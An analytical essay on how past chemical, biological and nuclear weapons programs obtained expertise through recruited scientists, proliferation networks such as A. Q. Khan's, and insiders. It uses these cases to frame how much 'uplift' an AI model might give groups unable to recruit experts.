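# Recruited experts as a source of weapons know-how, and who gains when AI can supply it

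## What weapons programs lack and what an expert supplies

Governments and armed groups that set out to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons have often lacked people who knew how to do it. Some hired scientists, bought training from smugglers, drew graduates into a cause, or used someone who already worked in a weapons laboratory. AI companies and governments now worry that an AI model could give similar knowledge to anyone who asks. Such a model might change very little for a state with the money and universities to recruit experts, but a good deal more for a small group that no trained chemist would join. The difference depends largely on what past programs lacked and how much of it a recruit could supply.

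### Materials, facilities, know-how, organization

A weapons program needs materials, facilities, know-how, and an organization that can use them. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis 2013), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, lists what a nuclear program requires: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, computing power, processing plants, a site for building and testing, and institutions that can run a very large construction project. The list, which Dennis calls incomplete, also includes money, though money is mostly a way to get the other items.

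The relative importance of materials, equipment and knowledge differs from weapon to weapon. Nuclear material is scarce, and making it takes expensive, specialized plants that are hard to hide. Most biological equipment has civilian uses and is sold openly. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar at George Mason University who interviewed former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists, thinks analysts made the mistake of applying nuclear assumptions to biology. They found no shortage of materials and concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says the main barrier is knowledge.

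*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) contains a long exchange between Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and reviewers of her 2014 book on the subject. One reviewer, Philip Egert, raised a more mundane obstacle: a terrorist group would need steady, clean electricity for years without anyone noticing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agreed, but said that Soviet laboratories had power shortages too.

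Organization is the easiest of the four needs to overlook, but the American bioweapons program suffered from the lack of it. The program had capable scientists and proper laboratories for almost three decades, yet never produced a weapon that suited the military. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes this to poor coordination, repeated reorganizations and low political priority. In an earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she concluded that a program can gather all the relevant information and expertise and still fail.

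### Written knowledge, tacit knowledge and running a team

Know-how is the ability to carry out a technical task. A person can have the ingredients and the instructions and still lack it, for example when baking bread for the first time. The recipe is written knowledge, while the baker's sense, by touch, of when the dough is ready is tacit knowledge, the part of know-how that people learn by practice or from a skilled person and find hard to put in writing. Serving forty restaurant dinners hot and in the right order also requires the ability to manage a team.

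*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) adopts Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's distinction between explicit knowledge, which can be passed on by impersonal means such as a document or computer file, and tacit knowledge, which cannot be passed on effectively that way. Export-control rules similarly separate "technical data", meaning blueprints, formulae and manuals, from "technical assistance", meaning training, skills and consulting (Montiel, 2025, *Intangible Threats*).

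The US government once tested how far written knowledge goes by itself. In the secret Nth Country Experiment, the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to produce a credible design from unclassified sources alone, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. However, the task ended at a design, which is still written knowledge.

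Livermore's own early history is better evidence about the step from paper to a working device. When the laboratory opened in 1952, its designers had access to everything the older laboratory at Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed badly. Dennis attributes the failures to a lack of tacit knowledge. That is probably part of the explanation, but the designers had also insisted on unfamiliar designs and materials, so we can't tell how much the missing knowledge mattered. The Soviet case is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Soviet scientists had stolen American plans and still took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project, but they had to build an entire nuclear industry in that time, and espionage could not have spared them the construction work.

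Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information for making centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, yet many of their machines destroyed themselves. The cause was a seemingly trivial habit among the technicians who assembled them. Carrigan estimates that the program lost a number of machines and probably weeks of work before finding it. Someone who had done the job before might have spotted it in an afternoon. But the Iranians did find it on their own, which is roughly what Dennis means by calling missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper.

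In other cases the delay lasted years. The Soviet laboratory Vector opened in the 1970s with accomplished civilian virologists, who spent about five years learning weapons work even with experienced weapons scientists from another facility to teach them. American bioweapons veterans, who had started without such teachers, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed around two decades. Dennis reports that an American laboratory takes roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative nuclear weapons designer, and that the country had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. These figures come from ambitious state programs that had to meet exacting military requirements. A group content with a cruder weapon would presumably need less time, though how much less is hard to say.

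Even experts misjudge how hard it is to make a biological weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make one, and the scientist said that of course they could. She then had the scientist go through the work stage by stage. Each stage turned out to require another skill, colleague or piece of equipment, and by the end the scientist had changed position. Former American weapons scientists also changed their minds this way. People tend to forget that they had to learn the skills they have, which is a reason to be cautious about any expert's offhand estimate of how easy the work would be, including estimates of what an AI model's advice would make possible.

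Team management is even harder to import. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to bother joining Los Alamos, because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated, as MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent. Dennis credits much of the project's success to the choice of General Leslie Groves, who had just built the Pentagon, to run it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that Groves also kept political leaders informed, which maintained the program's funding. The American bioweapons program had no one who did this. A brilliant scientist hired from abroad may lack both the ability and the standing to do any of this work.

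None of these boundaries is fixed. PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine for it. Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit Knowledge and the Biological Weapons Regime*, argue that information and communications technology has partly eroded tacit knowledge in the life sciences. AI may erode it further. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) shows that language models can study experts' decisions, work out the unstated rules behind them and turn those rules into plain steps that support novices. However, the physical feel of a task, unlike a decision, mostly leaves no record for a model to learn from. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is more sceptical, arguing that assessments of AI and bioweapons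 overrate explicit knowledge and underrate both tacit knowledge and the work of joining the stages of a program together.

### How programs get outside experts

A recruited expert is a person with relevant training who works for a weapons program because someone hired, coerced, converted or persuaded them. Most simply, a government pays a foreign or domestic specialist. A program can also buy from a proliferation network, a group of suppliers, middlemen and specialists that sells weapons technology and training across borders. The best known is the network around the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, observes that the customers of such networks lack tacit knowledge and so depend on the supplier at the hub. Violent movements have usually had to rely more on belief than on salary, and have attracted educated members who then used their training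 for the cause, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did. Insiders are people who misuse the access their authorized jobs give them to weapons-relevant materials, designs or skills. They may work for someone else's program or act alone, without being recruited.

Other kinds of help involve no recruit, and including them would blur the comparison with an AI model. One government may assist another, as China did if press reports are right that it gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. Dennis judges that even this did little to speed up the Pakistani bomb, because Pakistan's scientists still had to learn to build one. A buyer may also get only hardware. Libya's ruler Muammar Qadhafi, for example, bought advanced Western arms that no one in the Libyan forces could use.

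The most important exclusion is a state's training of its own students, which is how most nuclear programs learned. Carrigan found that states that built nuclear weapons, or came close, almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. They sent their own scientists abroad, often under a civilian energy program, and brought them home. South Africa did this with great success, and five of its laboratory heads had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. After 1991, Western governments spent heavily to stop unemployed Soviet weapons scientists from selling their skills to hostile states. The mass exodus they feared never came, though many of those scientists did move to the West. It is doubtful that the spending prevented an exodus, because the Western programs progressed so slowly.

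Carrigan's finding suggests that a state that cannot hire an expert can educate one instead and wait. A terrorist group seldom has ten years, or a university to send people to. Even where experts did move, that does not prove they passed on their skills. In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Vogel noted that how a "brain drain" passes on weapons knowledge remains poorly understood.

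### Before, after, and compared with what

Judging what an expert contributed requires knowing what the program could do before the expert arrived, what it could do afterwards, and what else was limiting it. Those other limits matter because a program benefits only from help it can use. An excellent chemist adds little to a program with no laboratory, and only slightly more to one whose director fakes results out of fear.

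Scholars disagree about how to judge afterwards whether a weapons program succeeded. In the exchange that Eden and colleagues published, the political scientist Jacques Hymans complained that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley never clearly defined success. She replied that it meant a working weapon able to cause mass casualties. By that definition, the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, while Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo failed. But Hymans pointed out that South Africa's program had been asked mainly for assassination weapons, and had supplied them to death squads that used them extensively. It seems fairer to measure a program against what its leaders wanted, and to state separately how much harm it could have done.

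The same reasoning applies to AI, where the usual terms are "counterfactual" and "uplift". The counterfactual is what would have happened without the expert's or model's help. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available means, though organizations use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the UK's AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to harmful uses by bad actors, the research organization RAND counts any gain in human performance, and OpenAI has used the word for improvement from one model version to the next.

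Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, offer a formula for the harmful kind. They divide people's performance with AI by the performance of people without it:

U = (human with AI) / (human alone)

A ratio of 1 means the model added nothing, and a ratio of 5 means people performed five times as well with it. If people score zero alone but above zero with AI, the ratio has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a warning that someone previously incapable has become a threat.

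The people "alone" in this formula still have search engines, published documents and ordinary software, but no hired expert. That is the right comparison for a poor and isolated group, but it can exaggerate what AI adds for a rich state, which may be able to hire one. Suppose a program would need six years unaided, four with a hired specialist, and four with an AI model. The model saves two years compared with no help, but nothing compared with the specialist, except perhaps the salary and the risk of a defection. These figures are invented, but the choice of baseline can also decide the answer in real cases. This is also why the most interesting case is a person or group that wants such a weapon, lacks the know-how, and cannot realistically recruit someone who has it.

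Historical cases lack the controlled comparison that a good trial has. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that measuring the same people before and after they get help does not show that the help caused the change. The same problem arises in weapons programs, over longer periods. A program that hires a scientist in its third year and succeeds in its eighth has also had five years to learn from its own mistakes. Where a similar program without such a recruit exists, comparing the two helps a little.

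### What secrecy hides

Nearly everyone involved in these programs had reason to conceal them, so the known cases are not a fair sample. Even the number of states that have had biological weapons programs is uncertain. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, classified 44 states: 18 likely never had a program, three only considered one, and 23 had or likely had one. Terrorist programs are probably even harder to count, because terrorist cells leave fewer records than governments do.

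Governments also overestimate foreign weapons programs. The United States raced to build the atomic bomb because it believed Germany was doing the same, but the Germans had decided against a comparable effort at about the time President Roosevelt first approved the American one. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls American intelligence's record on foreign bioweapons decidedly weak, and Iraq in 2003 is the obvious example of overestimation.

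The known cases tend to be those that ended in an arrest, an inspection, a defection or an attack. A state that hired the right person and never admitted it doesn't appear in the histories, which leads historians to underrate what experts can do. Abandoned attempts bias the record in the other direction. A group that looked for a chemist, found none willing and went back to explosives would probably leave no trace, and that is the kind of group for which an AI model might matter most.

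## Scientists hired by state programs

Some of the foreign scientists who have worked on other countries' weapons signed contracts for large salaries, a few telephoned the buyer unasked, and others were coerced by soldiers who surrounded their homes. Their ability varied considerably, and their employers could not always judge it.

### Germans and Austrians in the Soviet atomic project

The Soviet Union began searching for German atomic scientists before the war in Europe ended. In March 1945 Lavrenty Beria, head of the secret police (the NKVD), proposed sending teams into Germany to find atomic technology and the people who had created it. About 40 Soviet atomic scientists went, some dressed as NKVD colonels. The country's only atomic laboratory had fewer than 100 staff, so its own research must nearly have stopped for two months, according to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*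 (Oleynikov, 2000). Oleynikov, a former group leader at a Russian nuclear weapons center, compared the Germans' later recollections with declassified Soviet accounts.

A few of the most eminent scientists went willingly. Gustav Hertz, who had won the 1925 Nobel Prize in physics, agreed with two colleagues in 1944 to go to the Soviet Union after the war. He thought he could not compete with American physicists and did not want their charity. One of the two colleagues, Manfred von Ardenne, flew to Moscow in May 1945 believing that he was only going to sign an agreement for a new institute. An interpreter at the airfield asked whether he had brought his children. Meanwhile, soldiers in Berlin were packing his laboratory into about 750 boxes.

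Nikolaus Riehl, the chief scientist of the company that produced Germany's uranium, had moved west of Berlin, hoping the British or Americans would get there first. Two Soviet physicists found him and asked him to come for a few days of discussions, but he stayed in the Soviet Union for ten years.

Other specialists came from prison camps. Max Steenbeck, a physicist from the Siemens company, wrote to the NKVD from a camp describing his skills. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian with a degree from Vienna's Radium Institute, joined him from a camp near Moscow. Many more agreed because they were hungry, and food parcels for relatives in Germany mattered greatly to them. Others were deported early one morning in October 1946, when soldiers surrounded houses across the Soviet zone and put the occupants on trains, though most of those specialists worked on rockets.

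Contracts gave the German scientists in the Soviet Union little protection, although the official Soviet history maintains that all of them came willingly under contract. Heinz Pose hired staff for a laboratory at Obninsk in 1946 on two-year terms. In 1948, after the contracts had run out and the authorities had fenced the site, two of the scientists declared a strike. The authorities imprisoned both, and one received 25 years in labor camps.

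The Soviet bomb followed stolen American plans, not a German design. After Hiroshima, Beria told von Ardenne to build a bomb. Von Ardenne realized that anyone who did so would never be allowed home, and suggested that his institute work on enriching uranium instead. Riehl's group gave the most immediate help by producing uranium metal for the first reactors with methods and equipment from its old company. Riehl received a first-class Stalin Prize after the first Soviet test in 1949. The Moscow Times' *German Role in Developing Soviet Nuclear Program Revealed in Newly Released Documents* (2025) reports that Russia's nuclear corporation has declassified questionnaires that Hertz and five other German scientists filled out.

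Steenbeck and Zippe's work on centrifuges came too late for that test. Steenbeck did the theory and Zippe ran the experiments, with a staff of more than 60 and later help from a factory in Leningrad. The first prototype plant opened only in 1957. A Soviet engineer named Sinjov later wrote that the German design had been impractical and that his own team had made it work, while Zippe recalled two years of joint experiments in Leningrad. Both had an interest in who got the credit, because Zippe had gone home and patented the machine. The design then shaped enrichment plants in Europe and Japan. Pakistan and Iraq eventually drew on it, and A. Q. Khan's customers bought later versions. Some of the largest benefits of the Soviet recruitment therefore went to countries that had never hired either man.

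The Soviet managers had a great advantage in dealing with these people because they employed excellent physicists of their own. Isaak Kikoin, who led the enrichment work, had tried to repeat Hertz's experiments in 1943, so he had a fair idea of what Hertz could offer. A professor came from Moscow to inspect Zippe's apparatus, and in March 1948 Moscow gave the centrifuge group one month to show a successful experiment or close. The group succeeded ten days before the deadline.

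The managers also assigned more than one group to the same problem. Tests with an instrument from Hertz's institute showed that von Ardenne's enrichment method kept falling short. A Soviet physicist got a rival version working first. Another distinguished chemist, Max Vollmer, designed a plant to make a material the bomb project turned out not to need, and the plant ran badly until the government closed it in 1962. A large program could absorb such failures and could usually recognize them.

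Oleynikov concludes that German resources saved the Soviet Union up to five years, but that figure covers materials and instruments as well as people. Soviet teams found some 300 tons of uranium compounds in Germany, at a time when the project's main laboratory had seven tons. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, believed the uranium alone had saved a year. It is difficult to say how much the scientists added, though several of their Soviet colleagues remembered working beside them as an education. By 1952 the Soviet authorities felt able to take the Germans at the largest site off secret work. A CIA report found that the authorities then held them for about two and a half years, until their knowledge was out of date. The authorities began sending them home in March 1955.

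### Ronald Richter and the buyer who cannot check

Argentina hired the physicist Ronald Richter, a follower of von Ardenne, and got nothing. Richter arrived with a group around the German aircraft designer Kurt Tank and talked of nuclear-powered airplanes and of controlling fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei that powers the sun. Tank introduced him to President Juan Perón, who was delighted, according to an account published by the Argentine naval association Centro Naval. Richter promised energy for industry, so this was not strictly a weapons program, but it is the clearest case of a government paying for nuclear expertise that the person it hired did not have.

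Argentina had physicists who could have examined Richter's proposal, but Perón was at odds politically with the best of them and preferred not to ask. He was also inclined to believe that anything a German scientist undertook would succeed, according to a letter in Physics Today's *More on the Value of Ronald Richter's Work*. Richter received unlimited funds, a laboratory on an island in a Patagonian lake, and an appointment as the president's personal representative in the area. The letter puts the cost at $300 million in mid-1950s dollars. That figure seems much too high, since it amounts to $1 million for each of the laboratory's 300 workers.

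Perón appointed a committee of five to investigate the project. One member, the physicist José Balseiro, refuted its central idea with order-of-magnitude calculations, rough estimates meant to be right only within a factor of ten or so. Luzuriaga (2005), in *Even in Translation, Richter's 'Science' Unimpressive*, regretted that most such challenges to Richter were available only in Spanish, since physicists were still exchanging letters about the value of his work half a century later. In December 1952 newspapers reported that the government had dismissed all three hundred workers and arrested Richter, though Physics Today's *End of a Project* (1953) noted that no official had confirmed the story.

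Anyone who recruits an expert faces Perón's difficulty. A government hires a specialist because it lacks certain knowledge, and without that knowledge it can't easily test the specialist, because it doesn't know which questions to ask or whether an answer is good. Delay doesn't show that the specialist is wrong, since real programs also run late. The Soviet centrifuge, which did work, took about a decade to reach a prototype plant. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because a program hiding from foreign intelligence services can't easily send its design out for a second opinion.

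The remaining evidence is indirect, such as a person's nationality, former employer, friends and confidence, and Perón relied on evidence of this kind. Looking for signs of lying would not have helped him much either, because Richter may well have believed in the idea, and a sincere enthusiast can be harder to detect than a swindler.

This verification problem is worst for governments with no physicists of their own, which have the most to gain from a competent foreigner and are the least able to identify one. The Soviet Union could judge Hertz because it had Kikoin, but a country with physicists of his ability can do a good deal without Hertz. Argentina had an inexpensive remedy available at home. After the affair, its atomic authorities put more effort into training their own people, with Balseiro among the teachers.

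### Centrifuge specialists in Iraq

In a 1993 interview, an engineer from Iraq's late-1980s centrifuge program described how the team dealt with a potential foreign helper. They tested the person's knowledge, asked for a few samples and then a few more, and never signed a contract immediately. For this to work, the engineer said, "you must know a lot yourself." The interview appears on exportcontrols.info, a website about illegal nuclear trade.

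Testing samples before buying works best for goods. When a French dealer offered the Iraqis a specialized metal in 1988, they requested samples, had a German company analyze them, and asked for better ones before signing with the dealer's contact. Advice is harder to sample, because a buyer who has heard enough to judge it may already have what they wanted.

The most useful advisers had worked at MAN, a German company that developed centrifuges. One of them, Walter Busse, telephoned H+H Metalform, a German firm that supplied Iraq. exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* reports that the call surprised Hinze, who ran the firm. Iraq had secretly bought half of H+H in 1987, when the firm was short of money. A second MAN veteran, Bruno Stemmler, hoped for a professorship at the University of Baghdad. Early in 1989 he told Karl Heinz Schaab, a friend and former colleague,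 about the work.

Schaab's motives were ordinary. He left MAN in 1982 after twelve years as a laboratory technician, convinced that his superiors had taken his inventions and kept his name off valuable patents. He and his wife started a small company, which struggled to find interesting work. In exportcontrols.info's *Personal Reflections on Cooperation with Iraq in the 1980s*, Schaab stressed that the Iraqi orders would give his employees better pay and more skilled jobs. He also said he would never have got involved without Stemmler, whom he wanted to help get the professorship.

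Iraq first hired Schaab to armor three cars, under a contract worth about 500,000 marks, according to exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*. The contract let both sides get acquainted and gave Schaab an explanation for doing business with Baghdad, though the German government later refused to let him export the cars. By the time he met the Iraqis that spring, in an Austrian village because they had no German visas, he knew they wanted help with centrifuges. Four more letters of credit, worth about a million marks in all, followed between September 1989 and early 1990.

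At the Austrian meeting, one Iraqi asked a question so well informed that Schaab assumed Stemmler or Busse had supplied it. In Baghdad, the Iraqis showed him a drawing of a machine and asked whether it was an old type or a new one. These may have been tests or just questions, but the Iraqis could compare what three former colleagues told them, while Perón had only Richter to consult.

Schaab had practical skills that the program badly needed. One reason the Iraqis turned to him was that H+H had not managed to make an important part to the required standard. Ubeidy, a senior figure in the Iraqi centrifuge program, called Schaab "very good with his hands". When Stemmler and Schaab worked on the same problems at MAN, Stemmler had handled the theory and Schaab the practical work, so hiring both gave Iraq something closer to a working team than hiring one famous expert would have.

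Iraq's engineers also faced pressure that their foreign helpers could largely avoid. During talks in September 1989, Schaab said that he could not deliver everything on the proposed schedule. Ubeidy, shaking, begged Schaab to sign, saying that otherwise his superiors would cut off his head. Schaab signed after Hinze privately told him that he need not meet the dates, so the schedule would have been a very poor guide for managers in Baghdad to when the parts would arrive.

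Some people at MAN knew by September 1988 that Busse and Stemmler were helping an Arab country, and one former subordinate told Busse never to visit his workshop again. German authorities had a chance to stop the work in July 1989, when police detained Busse, Stemmler, Hinze and a fourth man. They questioned the men for a day and released them without charges, and the work continued.

The Germans supplied Iraq with equipment, parts, secret technical information and the know-how to use them. A defense lawyer for Schaab and Hinze later acknowledged in the Institute for Science and International Security's *German Companies' Deliveries to Areas of Tension* that this had allowed Iraq to save on research and development. But the help went mainly into prototypes, and the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort before Iraq had a bomb, so nobody can say how many years the help would have saved.

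A German court gave Schaab only a minor conviction for illegal exports in 1993. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's military industries, defected in August 1995. Iraq then disclosed far more about its nuclear program, including how much Schaab had helped, and the German government reopened his case, according to exportcontrols.info.

### Rocket engineers in Egypt

Egypt had less trouble judging its German recruits, but it had difficulty keeping them. President Gamal Abdel Nasser recruited engineers who had worked on the V-1 and V-2, the weapons Germany fired at Britain, so their record was public. A test launch would also show whether their rockets worked.

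The engineers first visited in April 1960. In late 1961 three leading figures moved to Egypt and recruited about 35 experienced scientists and technicians. The Jerusalem Post's *An atmosphere of near panic* describes huge salaries, luxurious quarters, and an organization kept apart from the rest of the Egyptian army. The separation helped secrecy, though it can't have helped Egyptian officers learn the work. A colleague, Heinz Krug, stayed in Germany to run a company that served as the group's European front.

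It is uncertain whether this was a program for weapons of mass destruction, since rockets by themselves are only a means of delivery. Otto Joklik, an Austrian scientist on the project, said the rockets would carry radioactive waste, and Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles* repeats his account. Israel, which learned of the missiles only when Egypt announced them, took the threat very seriously.

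Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion ordered the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, to stop the project. In September 1962 Krug vanished in Munich. The Mossad sent letter bombs and tried to frighten the others into leaving. By March 1963 Ben-Gurion had lost patience and demanded that the Mossad's chief, Isser Harel, resign, which effectively ended the campaign. The engineers had left by the end of that year, according to Wikipedia's *Operation Damocles*, which credits both diplomatic pressure and the violence, though it is unclear how much each contributed. The Mossad later wrote a study of the affair. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Stopping the Development of Weapons of Mass Destruction* suggests that the episode may show the harm excessive zeal can do.

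Stalin's government could hold its specialists for ten years, whether or not their contracts had expired, whereas Egypt's employees could go home to Germany. High pay attracted them, but the program depended on about three dozen foreigners, so it was easy to disrupt by frightening them or offering them something better. Iraq's German suppliers also feared retaliation in the 1980s for helping Iraq, and in the 1990s they feared that Iraq would punish them for talking about it.

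### The former Soviet specialist in Iran

In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, reported "strong indications" that a foreign expert had assisted Iran's work on explosives relevant to a nuclear weapon. The IAEA (2011) did not name him but said he had spent much of his career in another country's nuclear weapons program. It said it had verified through three separate routes, including the expert himself, that he was in Iran from about 1996 to 2002.

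News organizations soon identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, a Russian-born specialist with a Ukrainian passport. He had worked for about three decades at Chelyabinsk-70, a secret Soviet weapons laboratory. In 1995, while looking for work, he contacted the Iranian embassy and offered his skill in making nanodiamonds, tiny synthetic diamonds used for grinding and polishing. Explosions can produce them, and understanding explosions is also useful in nuclear weapons. An Iranian official, Seyed Abbas Shahmoradi, gave him a contract.

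Danilenko told RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, that he had lectured for six years on making diamonds and done nothing else. He called himself a "computer dummy" who knew nothing of nuclear physics, and he argued that Iran would hardly have let him leave so freely if he had known its greatest secrets. He did not deny that his Soviet work had been highly classified.

In *IAEA's "Soviet Nuclear Scientist" Never Worked on Weapons*, the journalist Porter (2011) went further and claimed that Danilenko had worked only on nanodiamonds from the start of his career. Gorwitz disputed this in *Vyacheslav Danilenko*, arguing from published records that Danilenko had worked on explosive systems important to Soviet nuclear weapons. Gorwitz seems to have the stronger argument, but a career in weapons does not establish what Danilenko taught in Tehran.

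David Albright, a former UN inspector, thought the diamond story "preposterous". His best argument is that Shahmoradi was an odd person to be hiring a diamond maker. Shahmoradi headed the Physics Research Center, which Albright says then ran Iran's entire secret nuclear sector. Albright also pointed to a 2003 Iranian experiment using an instrument that Danilenko had described in a paper more than a decade earlier. The experiment may suggest that Danilenko helped, but the Iranians could have learned about the instrument from the paper alone. Albright also noted that an admission could put Danilenko in serious trouble under Russian security law, so one would expect a denial from him whether or not it was true.

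In its final assessment, the IAEA (2015) used weaker language, saying that Iran "could have benefitted" from the expert. Iran confirmed that he had been in the country from 1996 to 2001 but insisted that his work concerned nanodiamonds. The agency also concluded that Iran had coordinated activities relevant to a nuclear device before the end of 2003, and that any that continued afterwards were not part of a coordinated effort. The expert's presence is therefore well established and his help with a weapons project is plausible, but the effect of any help on the project's schedule is unknown.

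If the IAEA was right in 2011, Iran did not have to search for its expert, test him for years or guard him. His career at Chelyabinsk-70 showed his expertise, and the diamond business gave him an innocent reason to visit, which he may have believed. Such a cover story can reassure the seller as well as deceive inspectors. The professorship Stemmler hoped for had reassured Schaab in the same way, at least at first.

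### The scientists who stayed

Western governments feared an exodus of Soviet weapons scientists like Danilenko. Russian state funding for science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, and salaries also fell sharply. Technicians, retired staff and administrators of the weapons complexes held sensitive knowledge too, so senior scientists were only some of the possible sellers.

The main response was to give the scientists other work. The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow arranged joint research with Western organizations and tried to find commercial uses for Russian discoveries. In *From Russia, with Labs*, Hollon called it a "risk manager" because its real importance lay in keeping weapons scientists occupied. According to the Stimson Center, American threat-reduction programs aimed to help thousands of former Soviet weapons scientists find jobs. Concern remained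 after almost a decade of such aid, and for that reason RFE/RL called a report on the subject from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, disturbing.

Yet Schweitzer observed in *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) that few weapons specialists were known to have sold secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories, many to become traders and handymen. By the early 2000s the threat had faded from public attention. Deborah Yarsike Ball of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the sociologist Theodore Gerber thought this was premature. In their PONARS Eurasia memo, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, they complained that they had seen no evidence that the Western programs worked.

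Ball and Gerber surveyed more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied and been turned down, and 38 percent had never applied. According to Ball, no earlier study had systematically compared participants in the American programs with nonparticipants. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue* summarizes a 2004 lecture in which Ball described the survey's design and results, and *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) presents the full study.

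Twenty-one percent of the scientists said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their fields. The share was 12 percent among those with Western grants and 25 percent among the rest. Older scientists, women, and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Experience in weapons research made no difference.

Ball concluded that "the programs work". The 13-point gap is too big to dismiss as chance, since with about 300 people in each group, sampling error would not often produce a gap of more than about six points. But the grants were not awarded at random. Scientists who win Western money probably have more foreign contacts and better prospects than those who never apply, and they might have been less interested in Pyongyang anyway. The rejected applicants would make a fairer comparison, but there were only about 70 of them, and the 25 percent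 figure combines them with people who had not applied. The survey also found that holders of Western grants were less willing to go than scientists with only Russian grants. This makes it less likely that being good enough to win a grant explains the result by itself, but it doesn't settle whether the programs caused the gap.

The State Department's ISTC program funded the survey to evaluate its own work, so grant holders might reasonably have hesitated to say that North Korea appealed to them. The Ministry of Atomic Energy, which ran Russia's nuclear weapons complex, had also refused access to its institutes, so the survey did not cover them. The question asked only what people would consider doing, which is far from actually leaving.

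Even if the answers were honest and the grants caused the whole difference, 120 out of every thousand scientists would still be willing to go with grants, compared with 250 without them. That reduction is worthwhile, and it might justify the cost of the grants for a program worried about a single bomb designer. But it can't explain why there were so few known recruits, because 120 willing scientists per thousand is still a very large supply.

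Reluctance explains more of why so few scientists went. Three quarters of those without Western grants, many of whom must have been poor, did not say they would consider going. Ball reported that Russian scientists felt strongly responsible for how others used their research, and that most favored restrictions on weapons researchers working abroad. But reluctance does not fully explain it, because the other quarter of those without grants said they would consider going, and far fewer than a quarter of Russia's weapons scientists went to Iran or North Korea.

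The buyers and the practical difficulty of a deal probably explain the rest. There were few such states, and Carrigan's history of nuclear programs found that they had generally preferred to train their own people. Some demand existed, since Iran Times' *IAEA says Iran tinkers with bomb* mentions reports of Iranian scientists emailing Russian colleagues directly to invite them to lecture in Tehran. But a cautious buyer needed time to check a stranger, and a Russian seller risked prison. A chemist who only wanted to earn more could become a trader in Moscow or apply to a laboratory in the West without dealing with a foreign weapons ministry.

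The Western grants therefore helped lower the risk, but less than the scientists' own unwillingness and the scarcity of serious offers did. That judgment assumes that most cases are known. Schaab gave Iraq extensive help, and although German police questioned his associates while it was going on, its full extent emerged only after a defection. A few Russians could have done similar work undetected, though a large migration would have been much harder to hide.

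## The A. Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch contractor in the early 1970s. He used them to enrich uranium for Pakistan's bomb, and later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The Libyan sale is the best test of what such a network can deliver, because Libya ordered an entire enrichment plant, paid heavily for it, and never got one working.

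### Khan in the Netherlands and Pakistan

Khan studied in West Berlin and Delft and earned a doctorate in Belgium in 1972. That May he joined FDO, a laboratory that did contract work for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriched uranium with centrifuges. Within a week he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) reports that he had no clearance to enter the plant, but that his employers let him go and he returned many times.

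India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering his services. Late that year the Almelo plant asked him to translate documents on more advanced German centrifuges and left him alone with them for 16 days. He had already approached Pakistan when he got his best access. Krepon (2012) writes in *The Battle of the Khans* that Pakistan assigned Khan to collect useful plans.

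The Dutch authorities had worried about Khan's questions almost from the start. In October 1975 his employers moved him off enrichment work, and in December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. American intelligence officials, who wanted to keep watching him, twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence of nuclear espionage in 1983, but he won an appeal because he had never received a proper summons.

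According to an account published by the Acronym Institute, the list of companies may have been more valuable than the designs. That seems plausible, because a drawing shows what a part should look like, while an experienced supplier already knows how to make it. By buying finished parts, Pakistan could make up for some of the tacit knowledge it lacked.

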